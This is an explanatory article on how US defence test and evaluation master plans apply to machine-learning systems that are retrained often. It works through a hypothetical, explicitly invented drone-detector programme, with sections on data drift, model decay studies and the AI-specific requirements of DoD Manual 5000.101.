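# Test and evaluation master plans for machine-learning systems that keep changing

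## What a test and evaluation master plan is

A test and evaluation master plan (TEMP) is the document in which a US defence programme and its testers agree what they will test, when, with what people and money, and which decisions the tests will support. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, expects one for almost anything it buys through its acquisition system, from fighter aircraft to business software. Some programmes write a shorter document called a test and evaluation strategy, but the same rules govern both, so "TEMP" can refer to either.

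Those rules are in the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), manual 5000.100, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The official list of such manuals, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to July 2026 and shows no change to it. The Department uses the plan to support decisions about moving a programme from design to production to use, and to record an agreement between the testers and the programme manager, the official responsible for the system's cost, schedule and performance. The agreement matters because a programme manager who is late and over budget has good reason to want a shorter test than the testers do, and the plan settles that disagreement before there are any results.

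This arrangement suits systems that don't change after testing. If a radar passes its test in March, the radar that reaches a base in June is nearly the same. But a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and its developers can change that behaviour by supplying new examples, sometimes every few weeks. A hypothetical programme makes it easier to examine whether a TEMP can still work in practice for such a system. In this programme, a camera-based detector watches for small drones over air bases, and its developer retrains it every month. Every figure for the programme is invented.

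### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system. They use it to find faults and check technical requirements, and much of it is done on components. For the drone detector, this would mean checking whether the camera holds focus in desert heat, how many images a second the processor can handle, and how often the software finds the drone in a recorded picture.

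*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction, defines operational testing as realistic testing of the system that units will actually receive, under combat conditions and with typical military users. Evaluators mainly judge the system's operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its mission. Suitability is how well the unit can keep the system in use, given factors such as its reliability, maintenance, training needs and safety.

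So the test evaluates the unit as much as the equipment. A detector that finds every drone would still do badly if the guards had muted the alarm after a week of false alarms caused by pigeons. For the same reason, contractor employees may take part only to the extent that they would in real operations. If the developer's engineers won't be there to help the guards in service, they may not help them during the test.

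The Department of Defense sorts operational tests into five types, which differ mainly in how finished the system is:

- An early operational assessment looks for serious risks while the technology is still maturing, and may rest on documents, simulations and early test data.
- An operational assessment uses a system that is not yet ready for production or fielding, in conditions as realistic as the testers can manage.
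- The initial operational test is the big one: trained operators, realistic threats, and a system that matches what the factory or the software team will deliver.
- Follow-on operational tests come later, after a modification, a drop in performance, a new threat or a new mission.
- An operational demonstration serves programmes on a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding.

Live-fire testing determines whether the system and its crew can survive an attack and, for a weapon, whether it does enough damage to its target. The "fire" now includes cyberattack, electromagnetic interference and chemical or biological agents, as well as bullets and missiles. The drone detector has no weapon, so testers would not need to test its lethality, but they would still want to know what happens when someone jams its data link or breaks into the network that carries its alarms.

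The three kinds of testing can share events. For example, a developmental flight of target drones past the cameras may also give the operational testers data they need, provided that both sides have agreed beforehand how to judge whether the data qualify. But a programme with a full-rate production decision must still hold an initial operational test before it goes beyond its first small production run, according to *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Department's training school for acquisition staff.

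The armed services used to judge their own weapons with little outside check, and critics in Congress complained that the services went easy on systems they already wanted to buy. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, inside the Pentagon but outside the services. Each military department has an independent test agency that usually runs the tests. The director and staff, known here as the operational test office, review the plans of listed programmes, watch the tests, analyse the data themselves and report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. A major defence programme may not move past low-rate production until the office has submitted its report on the initial operational test. The Department cut the office back in 2025.

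### The three parts of the plan

Under the 2024 manual, a TEMP has three parts instead of the earlier four. They cover, in order, what the system is for, how the testers will examine it, and what the testing will cost.

Part one opens with the purpose of the document, including the upcoming decisions it supports. It then describes the mission, the places and conditions in which the system will work, the threats it will face, and the system itself. The Department of Defense wants the plan to justify the threats it lists and to describe any AI-enabled feature. For the detector, this part would commit the programme to particular kinds of drone, to night as well as day, and to fog or snow if the bases have them. A condition left out here is unlikely to be tested later. Part one also names the members of the test team and explains how the programme will collect and store data and who controls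 access to them.

Requirements also enter the plan at this point. The manual still refers to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which the armed forces formerly agreed what a new system must do. According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new process replaced it in January 2026.

Part two covers the test programme. It centres on the decision support key, a table that ties each decision to the measures and data it needs. The Department requires the schedule that follows to leave time between tests to correct faults, and time after a test to analyse the results before anyone has to decide. Part two then lists each event's objective, the exact configuration under test, the environment, the operators, the threats, and the number of runs or the method for setting it. Where statistics apply, the plan must include the sample size and measures such as confidence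 (roughly, the protection against mistaking chance for a real difference) and power (roughly, the likelihood of detecting a real difference).

Part two ends with risks and limitations, such as a test range that does not allow night flights or target drones that are slower than an enemy's. The plan has to describe each one, propose a way to reduce it, and list the extra resources this would take.

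The team uses two analyses to decide how much testing is enough. The first, the risk-based level of test assessment, covers factors such as the complexity of the system, the quality of earlier testing, how closely the test environment resembles operations, and how serious a failure would be. The team uses these to decide how much independent testing it needs and how much it can rely on earlier test events. In the second, the mission-based risk assessment, the team starts from the mission and works back to the components whose loss or corruption would make it fail. For the detector, the team would quickly identify the link between the camera and the guard post.

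Part three lists the test articles, target drones, ranges, instruments, operators, analysts, permits and budget by fiscal year, and assigns these resources to events. It is the part to check first, because a night test described in part two will not happen if part three assigns it no range, pilots or money.

### Who approves the plan

The programme manager first charters a working group, also called an integrated test team, while the acquisition strategy is still being developed. The group includes developmental and operational testers, users, intelligence staff, safety officers and specialists in fields such as statistics and AI. An early version of the plan goes out with the request for proposals, so that companies know before they bid what data and access the testers will expect.

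Who approves a TEMP depends on whether the programme is on the Pentagon's oversight list. Major defence programmes are on it by law. The operational test office can add others because of their cost, strong interest from Congress or the Department, or the critical capability they provide. The office approves the TEMPs for listed programmes, and the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may proceed, approves the rest.

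Developmental testing has a separate overseer, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary approves the developmental testing part of the plan for the largest programmes, those for which the Pentagon's acquisition chief makes the key decisions, and advises on others under developmental oversight. An older summary in the Department of Defense's *T&E Guidebooks and Companion Guides* calls the TEMP a signed agreement, with signatories ranging from the Under Secretary and the director to the lead test organisations and the programme manager.

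The final plan must reach its approver at least 30 calendar days before the decision it supports, unless the parties agree on another timetable. Operational and live-fire testing may not begin until the plan is approved, and the approval covers the projected funding. The Department of Defense also requires updates at later decisions, "as appropriate", and after major changes to the programme's funding, acquisition approach or capabilities. A companion manual, 5000.101 (Department of Defense, 2024), sets out further requirements for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

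### Milestones for hardware, releases for software

A large hardware programme passes through Milestones A, B and C, and the TEMP grows at each. At Milestone A, the programme starts to mature its technology and reduce the main risks. The TEMP is still an outline, but it must already include a strategy for live-fire testing and for an early operational assessment. Milestone B formally launches the programme and begins full engineering development. The TEMP must now cover contractor, developmental, operational and live-fire testing, and state how many articles the programme will buy for the initial operational test and the live-fire tests. At Milestone C, the programme may begin low-rate production or a limited deployment. The initial operational test follows, and the milestone decision authority uses its results to decide on full-rate production.

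These steps are usually years apart, which leaves time to revise a long document, circulate it and collect signatures. The design at the end of the process resembles the one the testers examined.

Software programmes can instead use the software acquisition pathway, which replaces milestones with releases. The minimum viable product is an early working version for users to try. The minimum viable capability release is the first version good enough to field, and further releases follow. Programmes must deliver their first capability within a year of obligating funds and add new capability at least once a year afterwards. The Department of Defense encourages a faster pace where practical.

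The Department wants testers involved throughout development, as far as resources allow, because they would never catch up if they arrived only at the end of each cycle. They watch the automated and manual tests, including tests of increments that nobody plans to deploy, decide which results they can trust for operational purposes, and note the gaps to cover next time. The TEMP must explain which tests are automated, how the team escalates a fault, and how test results will feed the yearly assessment of whether the software is worth having.

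The drone detector belongs on this pathway, but its monthly retraining is hard to fit into the timetable. If every retrained model counted as a separate decision, a plan due 30 days beforehand would take up the whole monthly cycle. The Department's wording makes this avoidable, since updates follow decisions only "as appropriate" and the parties can agree on other deadlines. Someone still has to write down in advance which releases the existing plan covers and which need a new one.

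### How the detector learns and how testers score it

The detector uses supervised learning, which means it learns from labeled examples. People first label what each image in a large collection shows, such as a drone, a bird or empty sky. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model images, compares its answers with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model gives mostly correct answers on the training images.

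A model can do well on the images it was trained on by memorising them, so developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to choose among versions and settings, such as how confident the model must be before it raises an alarm. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it to score the model at the end. A good validation score is weaker evidence than a good test score, because the developers picked the version that happened to do best on the validation images.

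Two numbers describe a detector's performance:

- Recall is the number of drones detected divided by the number of drones present.
- Precision is the number of alarms that really were drones divided by the number of all alarms.

If the cameras raise 100 alarms in a week and 80 of them are for drones, precision is 0.80, and the guards have responded to 20 birds. Precision doesn't account for drones the cameras missed. Recall does, because it is the share of all drones that were detected. Lowering the confidence needed for an alarm usually catches more drones but also flags more birds, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. A detector that raised an alarm at every image would have perfect recall but would be useless to the guards.

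The hypothetical detector must have a recall of at least 0.90. In its operational test, the evaluators showed it 1,000 images containing drones, and it detected drones in 930 of them.

| Images | Drones present | Drones detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 855 | 0.95 |
| Night | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 0.93 |

*All figures are invented.*

The detector passed even though it missed the drone in a quarter of night images. The overall figure is an average that weights day nine times as heavily as night (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93), so the detector passed partly because most of the test images were taken by day. Counting images also doesn't measure how well the detector would warn of an attack. A drone that crosses the field of view may appear in dozens of frames, and one detection might be enough to alert the guards, or might come too late to help.

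The score of 0.93 is for a locked model, one whose parameters stay fixed until somebody deliberately releases a new version. While the model is locked, the cameras run the same software that the evaluators tested. Retraining, usually on newer images, produces a new version and can change every parameter at once, so testers cannot pick out the changed lines and test only those. But the old version stays in service until the new one replaces it, so testers can evaluate the new version first. They lose that opportunity when a model learns in operation, because its parameters change during use with no separate release. Two bases that began with identical detectors could have different ones within weeks. The drone detector is locked between monthly releases and does not learn in operation.

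### A decision support key for the detector

The decision support key (officially the integrated decision support key) is the part of a TEMP that a decision-maker is most likely to use. According to DAU, the programme manager builds it by working out what people already know about the system, what they still need to know, and when they need to know it. The 2024 manual distinguishes three kinds of decision. Interim decisions need a preliminary evaluation of the system, a decision to field it or begin full-rate production needs a determination that it is effective and suitable, and updates after fielding need a revision of that determination. The detector's key is complete with three rows, one for each kind of decision.

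| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Where the data come from | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim: continue beyond the minimum viable product? | Preliminary recall and precision; processing speed; whether guards can make sense of the alarms | Contractor and developmental tests on recorded images; an operational assessment at one base | Recall on course for 0.90; no serious fault without a plan to fix it |
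| Fielding: install the first version at air bases? | Whether guards with the detector can protect a base; recall; reliability; resistance to jamming and intrusion | Initial operational test, including 1,000 drone images; live-fire testing of the network | Recall of at least 0.90 (result: 0.93) |
| Update after fielding: replace the current model with this month's? | Whether effectiveness or suitability has changed | Tests of the new version; reports from bases that use the current one | Recall of at least 0.90 |

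*All entries and figures for the detector are invented.*

Readers can use the table to find decisions that have no evidence planned for them (reading left to right) and tests that inform no decision and can be dropped (reading right to left). It also makes weak standards easy to spot. The second row sets one threshold for all images, which allowed the model to pass despite a recall of 0.75 at night. With separate thresholds of 0.90 for day and night, the same result would have been a failure, and the programme manager would have had to improve the model, restrict it to daylight or ask someone senior to accept the risk in their own name. It is far easier to settle this when writing the plan than after the cameras are installed.

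The third row is the hardest to apply to the detector. The Department of Defense describes the key as a "dynamic process", in which knowledge of the system becomes more definitive as more data come in. This fits a radar that matures over ten years, where each test adds to the last, but it fits the detector less well. A retrained model may be better than its predecessor on average and worse at something the predecessor did reliably, so evaluators cannot simply add new results to old ones. The third row might apply every few years for a hardware programme, but it applies twelve times a year for the detector. After the first of those releases, the cameras no longer run the model that scored 930 out of 1,000.

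## Why test results expire

The score of 0.93 describes how one model did on one collection of images, but the programme manager needed to know whether the detector would find enough of the drones that fly near air bases over the coming months. The test shows this only if the cameras run the model that the evaluators scored and the drones at the bases resemble those in the test.

Some notation helps to show what can go wrong. Let *f* stand for the model and *P* for the distribution of inputs, meaning all the scenes the cameras might meet, the right answer for each, and how often each one comes up. *R*(*f*, *P*) is then the recall of that model on that distribution, and *q* is the requirement, which is 0.90 for the detector. The detector is good enough when

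*R*(*f*, *P*) ≥ *q*

*R*(*f*, *P*) is an average over every drone that might appear, so evaluators can only estimate it from a sample. With 930 detections in 1,000 images, the usual 95% confidence interval for recall is about 0.91 to 0.95. This interval assumes that the images are independent, but frames from the same flight are not, so the true interval would be wider. More images would narrow the range, but only around the recall for the test's own mix of scenes. Evaluators could not estimate recall at night from even a million daylight images.

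The evidence expires when any of the three terms changes:

- The model *f* changes when the developer retrains it.
- The inputs *P* change when the drones, the birds, the weather, the cameras or the bases do.
- The requirement *q* changes when commanders need more from the system. If drones start to carry larger explosives and the Air Force raises the requirement to 0.95, a detector that passed with 0.93 now fails.

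An expired result is still true, since the old model did find 930 of those 1,000 drones. But it is no longer sufficient to show whether the current detector is good enough for the current job.

### More drones at night

Suppose the developer stops retraining and the same model runs all year. At first, nine drones in ten come by day, as in the test. Then their pilots begin to fly after dark. If *w* is the share of drones that come by day, the detector's recall is

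*R* = 0.95*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*) = 0.75 + 0.20*w*

| Drones by day | Drones by night | Recall | Missed per 1,000 drones | Meets 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.93 | 70 | Yes |
| 75% | 25% | 0.90 | 100 | Just |
| 50% | 50% | 0.85 | 150 | No |
| 0% | 100% | 0.75 | 250 | No |

*All figures are invented.*

At an even split, the detector misses more than twice as many drones as before and falls below its requirement, even though its parameters haven't changed. It fails the requirement once more than a quarter of the drones come at night. In a war, the enemy also has some control over *w*. Bad weather comes regardless of how well the cameras handle it, but an attacker who learns that the detector is weak in the dark has good reason to fly at night.

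The evaluators could have worked out this table on the day of the test, because they had recorded day and night results separately. Reweighting old results costs little and needs no new flights. But it works only for conditions the evaluators recorded, and the smallest group limits its precision. The test had just 100 night images, so the uncertainty range at an even split runs from about 0.81 to 0.89.

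### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change in *P* over time. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) divides it into changes in the inputs (*X*), changes in how often each right answer occurs (*Y*), and changes in the relation between the two.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and answer stays the same. A submarine classifier trained on recordings from the deep Atlantic would encounter it in the shallow, noisy Baltic. The detector's night flights are another example, because more of the camera images are dark but the correct label for a drone is the same.

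**Label shift** is a change in how common each class is. Suppose the detector raises an alarm for 2% of birds, and that 100 drones and 900 birds pass the cameras in an ordinary week. The guards get 93 real alarms and 18 false ones, so precision is 0.84. During the autumn migration, 9,000 birds pass instead. The guards still get 93 real alarms but now get 180 false ones, and precision drops to 0.34 (these figures are also invented). Recall is 0.93 in both weeks. Under a plan that sets a standard for recall alone, as the detector's does for its monthly updates, the migration week would pass, even though most of the alarms were false and the guards might be tempted to mute them.

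**Concept drift** is a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, if an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, a silhouette that used to mean "enemy" may now mean "ours". Concept drift would affect the detector if someone began to fly drones shaped like gulls. This kind of shift is the hardest for testers to handle because it can make the labels on old test images wrong, and a tester who reuses those labels may count a model's correct answers as errors. After the other two kinds of shift, the old labels are still right, and testers can reweight the images or add more.

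The three kinds often occur together. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* covers language models that were trained to find neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and then applied to reports from 2018 to 2022. The patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures and the software versions all shifted over that period. F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, also varied from one 90-day window to the next. For the smallest model, under the better of two training methods, it averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A tester who sampled only a good window could have overestimated the model's usual performance.

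### How fast models decay

Researchers measure decay by training a model on data up to some date, then testing it, without retraining, on later data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) did this with 32 datasets from weather, hospitals, airlines and finance, and four standard kinds of model, including a neural network. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on later data, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. A ratio of 1 means the error has not changed. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset.

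Some models' errors rose gradually, while others rose sharply after a long period of accuracy. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. If *f* is fixed and *R* changes by more than sampling noise, then *P* must have changed, so care is needed with Vela and colleagues' conclusion that data drift cannot by itself explain ageing. But they had picked datasets with no abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, so their result does suggest that shifts too small to cause alarm can make one model fail while another stays accurate.

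The 91% figure is four years old. It is also weak evidence about camera-based systems, because the models tested all predicted numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature or a flight's delay, and none processed images. The datasets chosen were smooth, so the figure is probably a poor guide to war, where abrupt change is normal.

Newer studies disagree about how quickly performance declines. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier of questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, for 52 weeks without retraining. The area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Retraining every quarter recovered much of the loss. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) likewise shows a widening gap between a model trained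 once, in January 2012, and one updated monthly.

*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examined forecasts of processor and memory use for a set of computers and found no gradual decline in accuracy common to all 16 series. In several series the error rose suddenly, and in one it later came back down. A yearly check could easily miss a failure like that.

Holzinger and Colletti's study is the closest to the detector's case because it includes images. They used 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 and trained models to tell male from female students. They put the results in a grid where each row is a model trained on all the data up to a certain period and each column is a test period. Each cell is one value of *R*(*f*, *P*), with accuracy in place of recall.

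When classifying portraits by sex, the better convolutional networks, a standard design for images, scored about 93% on new portraits from the period they were trained on and about 79% on later ones, a loss of nearly 14 points. The smallest of the simplest networks lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger loss to the accurate networks' reliance on details that separated the sexes well in one era and were the first to go out of fashion. On scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, most models lost only about 3 points on a different measure.

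The fourteen-point figure can't be used to predict how a drone detector will perform, because the portraits span a century, the pictures are tiny, and Holzinger and Colletti ran no formal significance tests. Their more useful warning is that the model with the best test score may degrade the most over time, so a programme that expects long gaps between updates shouldn't choose a model on that score alone.

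These studies give no standard shelf life for a test result. The loss over a year or more ranges from almost nothing to everything, depending on the pairing of *f* and *P*. The drone programme would therefore have to measure how long its own results last. It could do this with fairly little effort by keeping each month's model after replacing it and scoring it on images from later months, which would fill in a grid like the one for the portraits.

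### The Air Force's target-recognition trial

In the best-known military example, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost straight above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, carried in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, December 2021).

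The 90% figure was the program's own confidence in its answers while only 25% of them were right, so the two numbers do not show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the earlier conditions, and without one nobody outside the Air Force can say how far performance fell. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the trial cannot show which of them lowered performance. The whole account also rests on one general's spoken summary.

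It is still relevant to *P*. Simpson blamed the training data, and Defense One noted that armed forces often have plenty of images from one viewpoint and hardly any from others. Enemy missile launchers are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians. The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy, and with good reason. If the program's confidence had fallen with its accuracy, its users would have had a warning. Instead, they could have discovered the problem only by checking its answers against the truth.

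### Would it help to freeze the model?

One could object that the programme causes this problem by retraining the model every month. If it locked the model permanently, the 0.93 would still apply to the software in the cameras.

Freezing a model has some merit, because it holds *f* fixed and removes the risk that a new version will be worse at something nobody thought to check. Vela and colleagues note that high-risk industries such as healthcare have preferred to avoid automatic retraining. Some of the frozen models in their study stayed accurate for years.

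But freezing has no effect on *P* or *q*. Every decay study above froze its models on purpose, which made the decay visible. The detector that fell from 0.93 to 0.85 in the night-flight example was also frozen. An enemy can also take as long as he likes to find a frozen model's blind spots, and they will still be there when he returns.

Test evidence expires whether a programme retrains its model or freezes it. Retraining keeps the model close to current conditions, but each new version needs its own evidence, and comparing versions takes further work. Freezing preserves the evidence about the model, but conditions drift away from those in which it was tested. Freezing makes most sense where conditions change slowly and the programme can restrict use to what it tested, for instance by relying on the detector only in daylight. An air base that expects an attack can't count on conditions changing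 slowly or on being able to restrict use.

### From certifying a configuration to renewing the evidence

Testing can serve static certification or lifecycle assurance. Static certification establishes that a particular configuration passed. Lifecycle assurance renews the evidence whenever the model, its inputs or the requirement changes, for as long as the system is in use.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by an expert committee for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the Air Force's traditional process of static certification. An aircraft passes developmental testing, then operational testing, and goes to its first units. Testing ends some years later, when the Air Force declares the aircraft fully operational. The committee says this process has worked well for most weapons for 70 years, but concludes that it fails for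 AI because deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were missing from their training data. May Casterline, a co-chair of the committee, told Federal News Network that AI constantly needs retraining on new data from the field.

The Pentagon's developmental testers have come to a similar view. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and asks for evaluations that hold beyond the tested conditions, and even beyond the tested versions of the model. That last requirement is hard to meet, because a sample of images can support claims only about the model that processed them, not about a future version.

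A claim about future versions has to rest partly on how the developer makes them. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist for assessing this. For example, testers would ask whether the programme has a procedure for swapping in a retrained model and, if not, request a demonstration during live testing. The two analysts, from the research organisation MITRE, were still looking for pilot projects to validate the idea. A sound procedure makes a good model more likely but doesn't remove the need to test it.

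The main argument against lifecycle assurance is its cost. The guidebook itself predicts that the wider scope of evaluation will raise costs and lengthen schedules, and a one-time certificate signed by one official is much easier to budget for. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats this as a control problem in which the goal is to keep a model's reliability as steady as possible over time while limiting the programme's spending on interventions. Methods for operational testing are also underdeveloped. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, surveyed more than 200 papers for the operational test office and found that the academic work mostly concerns what the Pentagon would call developmental testing.

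Renewing evidence doesn't require repeating every test, because a result stays valid as long as the things it depends on stay the same. When the drone programme retrains its model, it has to measure recall again, but the jamming test of the data link remains valid because retraining doesn't affect the link. When pilots switch to night flights, the separate recall figures for day and night may both still hold, and only their weights in the overall figure need to change. When the Air Force raises the required recall to 0.95, the measured 0.93 is too low, and no new test flights are needed to establish that. The programme can tell these cases apart only if the TEMP records the model version, test conditions and requirement next to each result.

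## What US defence rules require for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the TEMP for a system that contains AI to cover eleven items beyond its ordinary contents. The operational test office issued the manual, which took effect on the same day as the general manual on TEMPs and governs only operational and live-fire testing. Some of the items deal with evidence that expires. But the manual sets no thresholds, and programmes have to meet its requirements within an approval process that can take longer than the month between versions of the detector.

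### Which systems the manual covers

The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Department of Defense buys through any of its acquisition pathways, including secret programmes. It focuses on supervised learning, the method behind the drone detector, because the Department considers this the most mature area for operational testing. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards; generative AI, which produces text, images or code; and "other advanced types of AI", which it does not define. The Department intends to update the manual once test procedures for these methods mature.

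A programme that buys an excluded system, such as a chatbot, must still write a TEMP under the general manual, but it has no official list of AI matters to include. The exclusion also fits poorly with the rest of 5000.101, which requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, mainly a fault of generative models. The glossary defines these as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. If the developer replaced the drone detector with a generative model that described each scene in words, the eleven items would stop applying, even though the system would be harder to test. The Pentagon also wants to adopt such models quickly, and its January 2026 strategy allows 30 days from a frontier model's release, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

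### The eleven items

Two of the items are documents called data cards and model cards. A data card describes a dataset, including its sources, how it was labelled and its intended use. A model card describes a trained model, including its test results under various conditions and the uses it suits.

The placements below come from matching the eleven items against the contents that the Department of Defense prescribes in the general manual. The Department itself doesn't assign the items to sections of the TEMP.

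| What the TEMP must contain | Place in an ordinary TEMP | Entry for the drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A basis in the two risk analyses | Part two, decision support key | A missed drone could destroy a parked aircraft, so independent testers score every version |
| 2. Data cards | Part one, data management | Bases, cameras, seasons and hours covered by the images; who labelled them |
| 3. The process for building and maintaining the test data and the independent test data | Part one, data management; part three, data resources | A team outside the developer labels 200 new drone images a month, half of them taken at night |
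| 4. Model cards | Part one, system description | Recall of 0.95 by day and 0.75 by night; no results for snow |
| 5. Model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and the way the team will derive others | Part two, decision support key | Recall and precision, plus the seconds of warning that guards receive |
| 6. Modelling and simulation, with a strategy for checking them | Part two, event descriptions; part three, simulation resources | Simulated attacks by 50 drones at once, checked against real flights of five |
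| 7. A strategy for evaluating how people and machine work together | Part two, event descriptions | Guards work full night shifts while testers count the real alarms they ignore |
| 8. Alignment with the Department's ethical principles for AI | Part one, mission and system description | A log shows which version raised each alarm; guards can switch the detector off |
| 9. Metrics to re-evaluate during operations | Part two, decision support key | Recall by day and by night for every version; guards' response times every year |
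| 10. A strategy for evaluating system safety | Part two, event descriptions and risks | The effect of a false alarm that closes the runway to an aircraft low on fuel |
| 11. A system monitoring plan | Part two, data sources; part three, budget | Weekly review of missed drones and of the share of sightings at night |

*All entries and figures for the detector are invented.*

Some of these entries would be out of date within a month. The recall figures on the model card, for example, apply to only one version of the model. Seeking a new signature on the whole TEMP each time two numbers change would make little sense. The Department of Defense allows a digital TEMP, provided that a configuration management plan makes every change traceable and visible to the main parties. The detector's TEMP could therefore specify what a model card must contain and link to the current one.

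The ethical principles in item 8 are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two of them affect test planning. Under the manual's definitions, a reliable system is one that the Department tests within its defined uses over its entire life cycle, and a governable system is one that people can disengage or deactivate when it behaves in unintended ways. A programme could not show that it follows either principle through a single test before fielding.

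### Metrics to measure again after fielding

Item 9 covers the metrics that a programme will need to re-evaluate while the system is in service, because it has evolved or the threat has changed. The Department of Defense gives new sensors, data and data feeds as examples of evolution. In the earlier notation, these are changes in the model *f* and the inputs *P*. The item does not cover changes in the requirement *q*, although the general manual calls for a revised TEMP after a major change in capability.

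"New data" might mean new training images or only new inputs. But the manual also requires operational test agencies to support the evaluation of changes that result from "intentional model updates or model drift". Monthly retraining is an intentional model update, so the programme can't reasonably argue that item 9 applies only when it buys new cameras.

The item calls for measures of operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, for weapons, lethality. A monthly recall score isn't enough. If a new version raised twice as many false alarms, a computer could count them overnight on recorded images, but testers would need real guards to see whether they still responded. The programme might repeat the test with guards once a year and after any release that doubles the false alarms. The Department sets no interval, so the programme has to propose one and defend it to the approver.

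A cautious approver would then check that part three of the TEMP budgets for every metric under item 9 in each year the detector is in service.

### The system monitoring plan

Item 11 requires the TEMP to include a plan to "identify and address" changes to the design or the environment that may require more operational or live-fire testing. A dashboard that nobody has to act on could identify such changes but would not address them.

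Design changes are easier to identify than changes in the threat, because somebody makes them on purpose. If the developer switches to a cheaper camera lens, the programme needs only a rule that the developer must report it. The programme gets no such report when an enemy buys quieter drones with a different outline, so the monitoring plan has to specify what data the bases will collect, how often someone will review them and who can order a test.

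The test organisations must also enable timely detection of drift and support monitoring of the fielded system. The Department of Defense suggests automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the detector, returning to an earlier version requires keeping last month's model ready to run at every base. It also requires knowing that the older model is still good enough, since the evidence for it has been ageing too.

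Programmes may not be close to doing this. In a Government Accountability Office survey described in KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of ten officials on Pentagon AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey also concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, so it does not measure compliance with the manual.

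### Upkeep of the test data

Item 3 requires a description of how the programme will build and maintain its ordinary test data and its independent test dataset, which the developer never sees. Maintenance matters because of drift. The programme manager must also work with the test organisations to appoint a trusted agent to support this work. The test organisations must hold back data for their independent tests.

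But the Department's language is weaker on whether the test data must grow. Operational testing "may include" enlarging the independent test dataset to make it more comprehensive, and the requirements and test plans "should" define that growth. A TEMP must therefore describe how the dataset will be maintained, but a process that only kept the original 1,000 drone images safe and correctly labelled might comply. The approver would have to notice that it added no new kinds of drone.

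### Triggers and training schedules in other documents

Two of the most useful requirements for a changing system are outside the TEMP. The programme manager must write a plan for sustaining the system after deployment that includes the criteria that will trigger new operational testing, live-fire testing and performance reports. The manager must also consider whether the programme can build data pipelines to update the AI as missions change.

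The other requirement applies to the test plans that the test organisations write for their own operational and live-fire testing. These plans must state when, how and how often the developer trains the model, including any training during the test. They must also identify the testing, regression checks (for anything an update has broken) and validation that each round of training requires, track model and data versions, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests.

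Training in the middle of a test can make the result meaningless. Suppose the developer retrains the detector halfway through the operational test. The old version finds 450 of the first 500 drones and the new one finds 480 of the next 500. The combined recall is 0.93, but neither version scored 0.93: the first scored 0.90 and the second 0.96. Part of the difference may also come from easier images in the second half. Evaluators can untangle this only if the plan makes them record which version processed which image. (These figures are invented too.)

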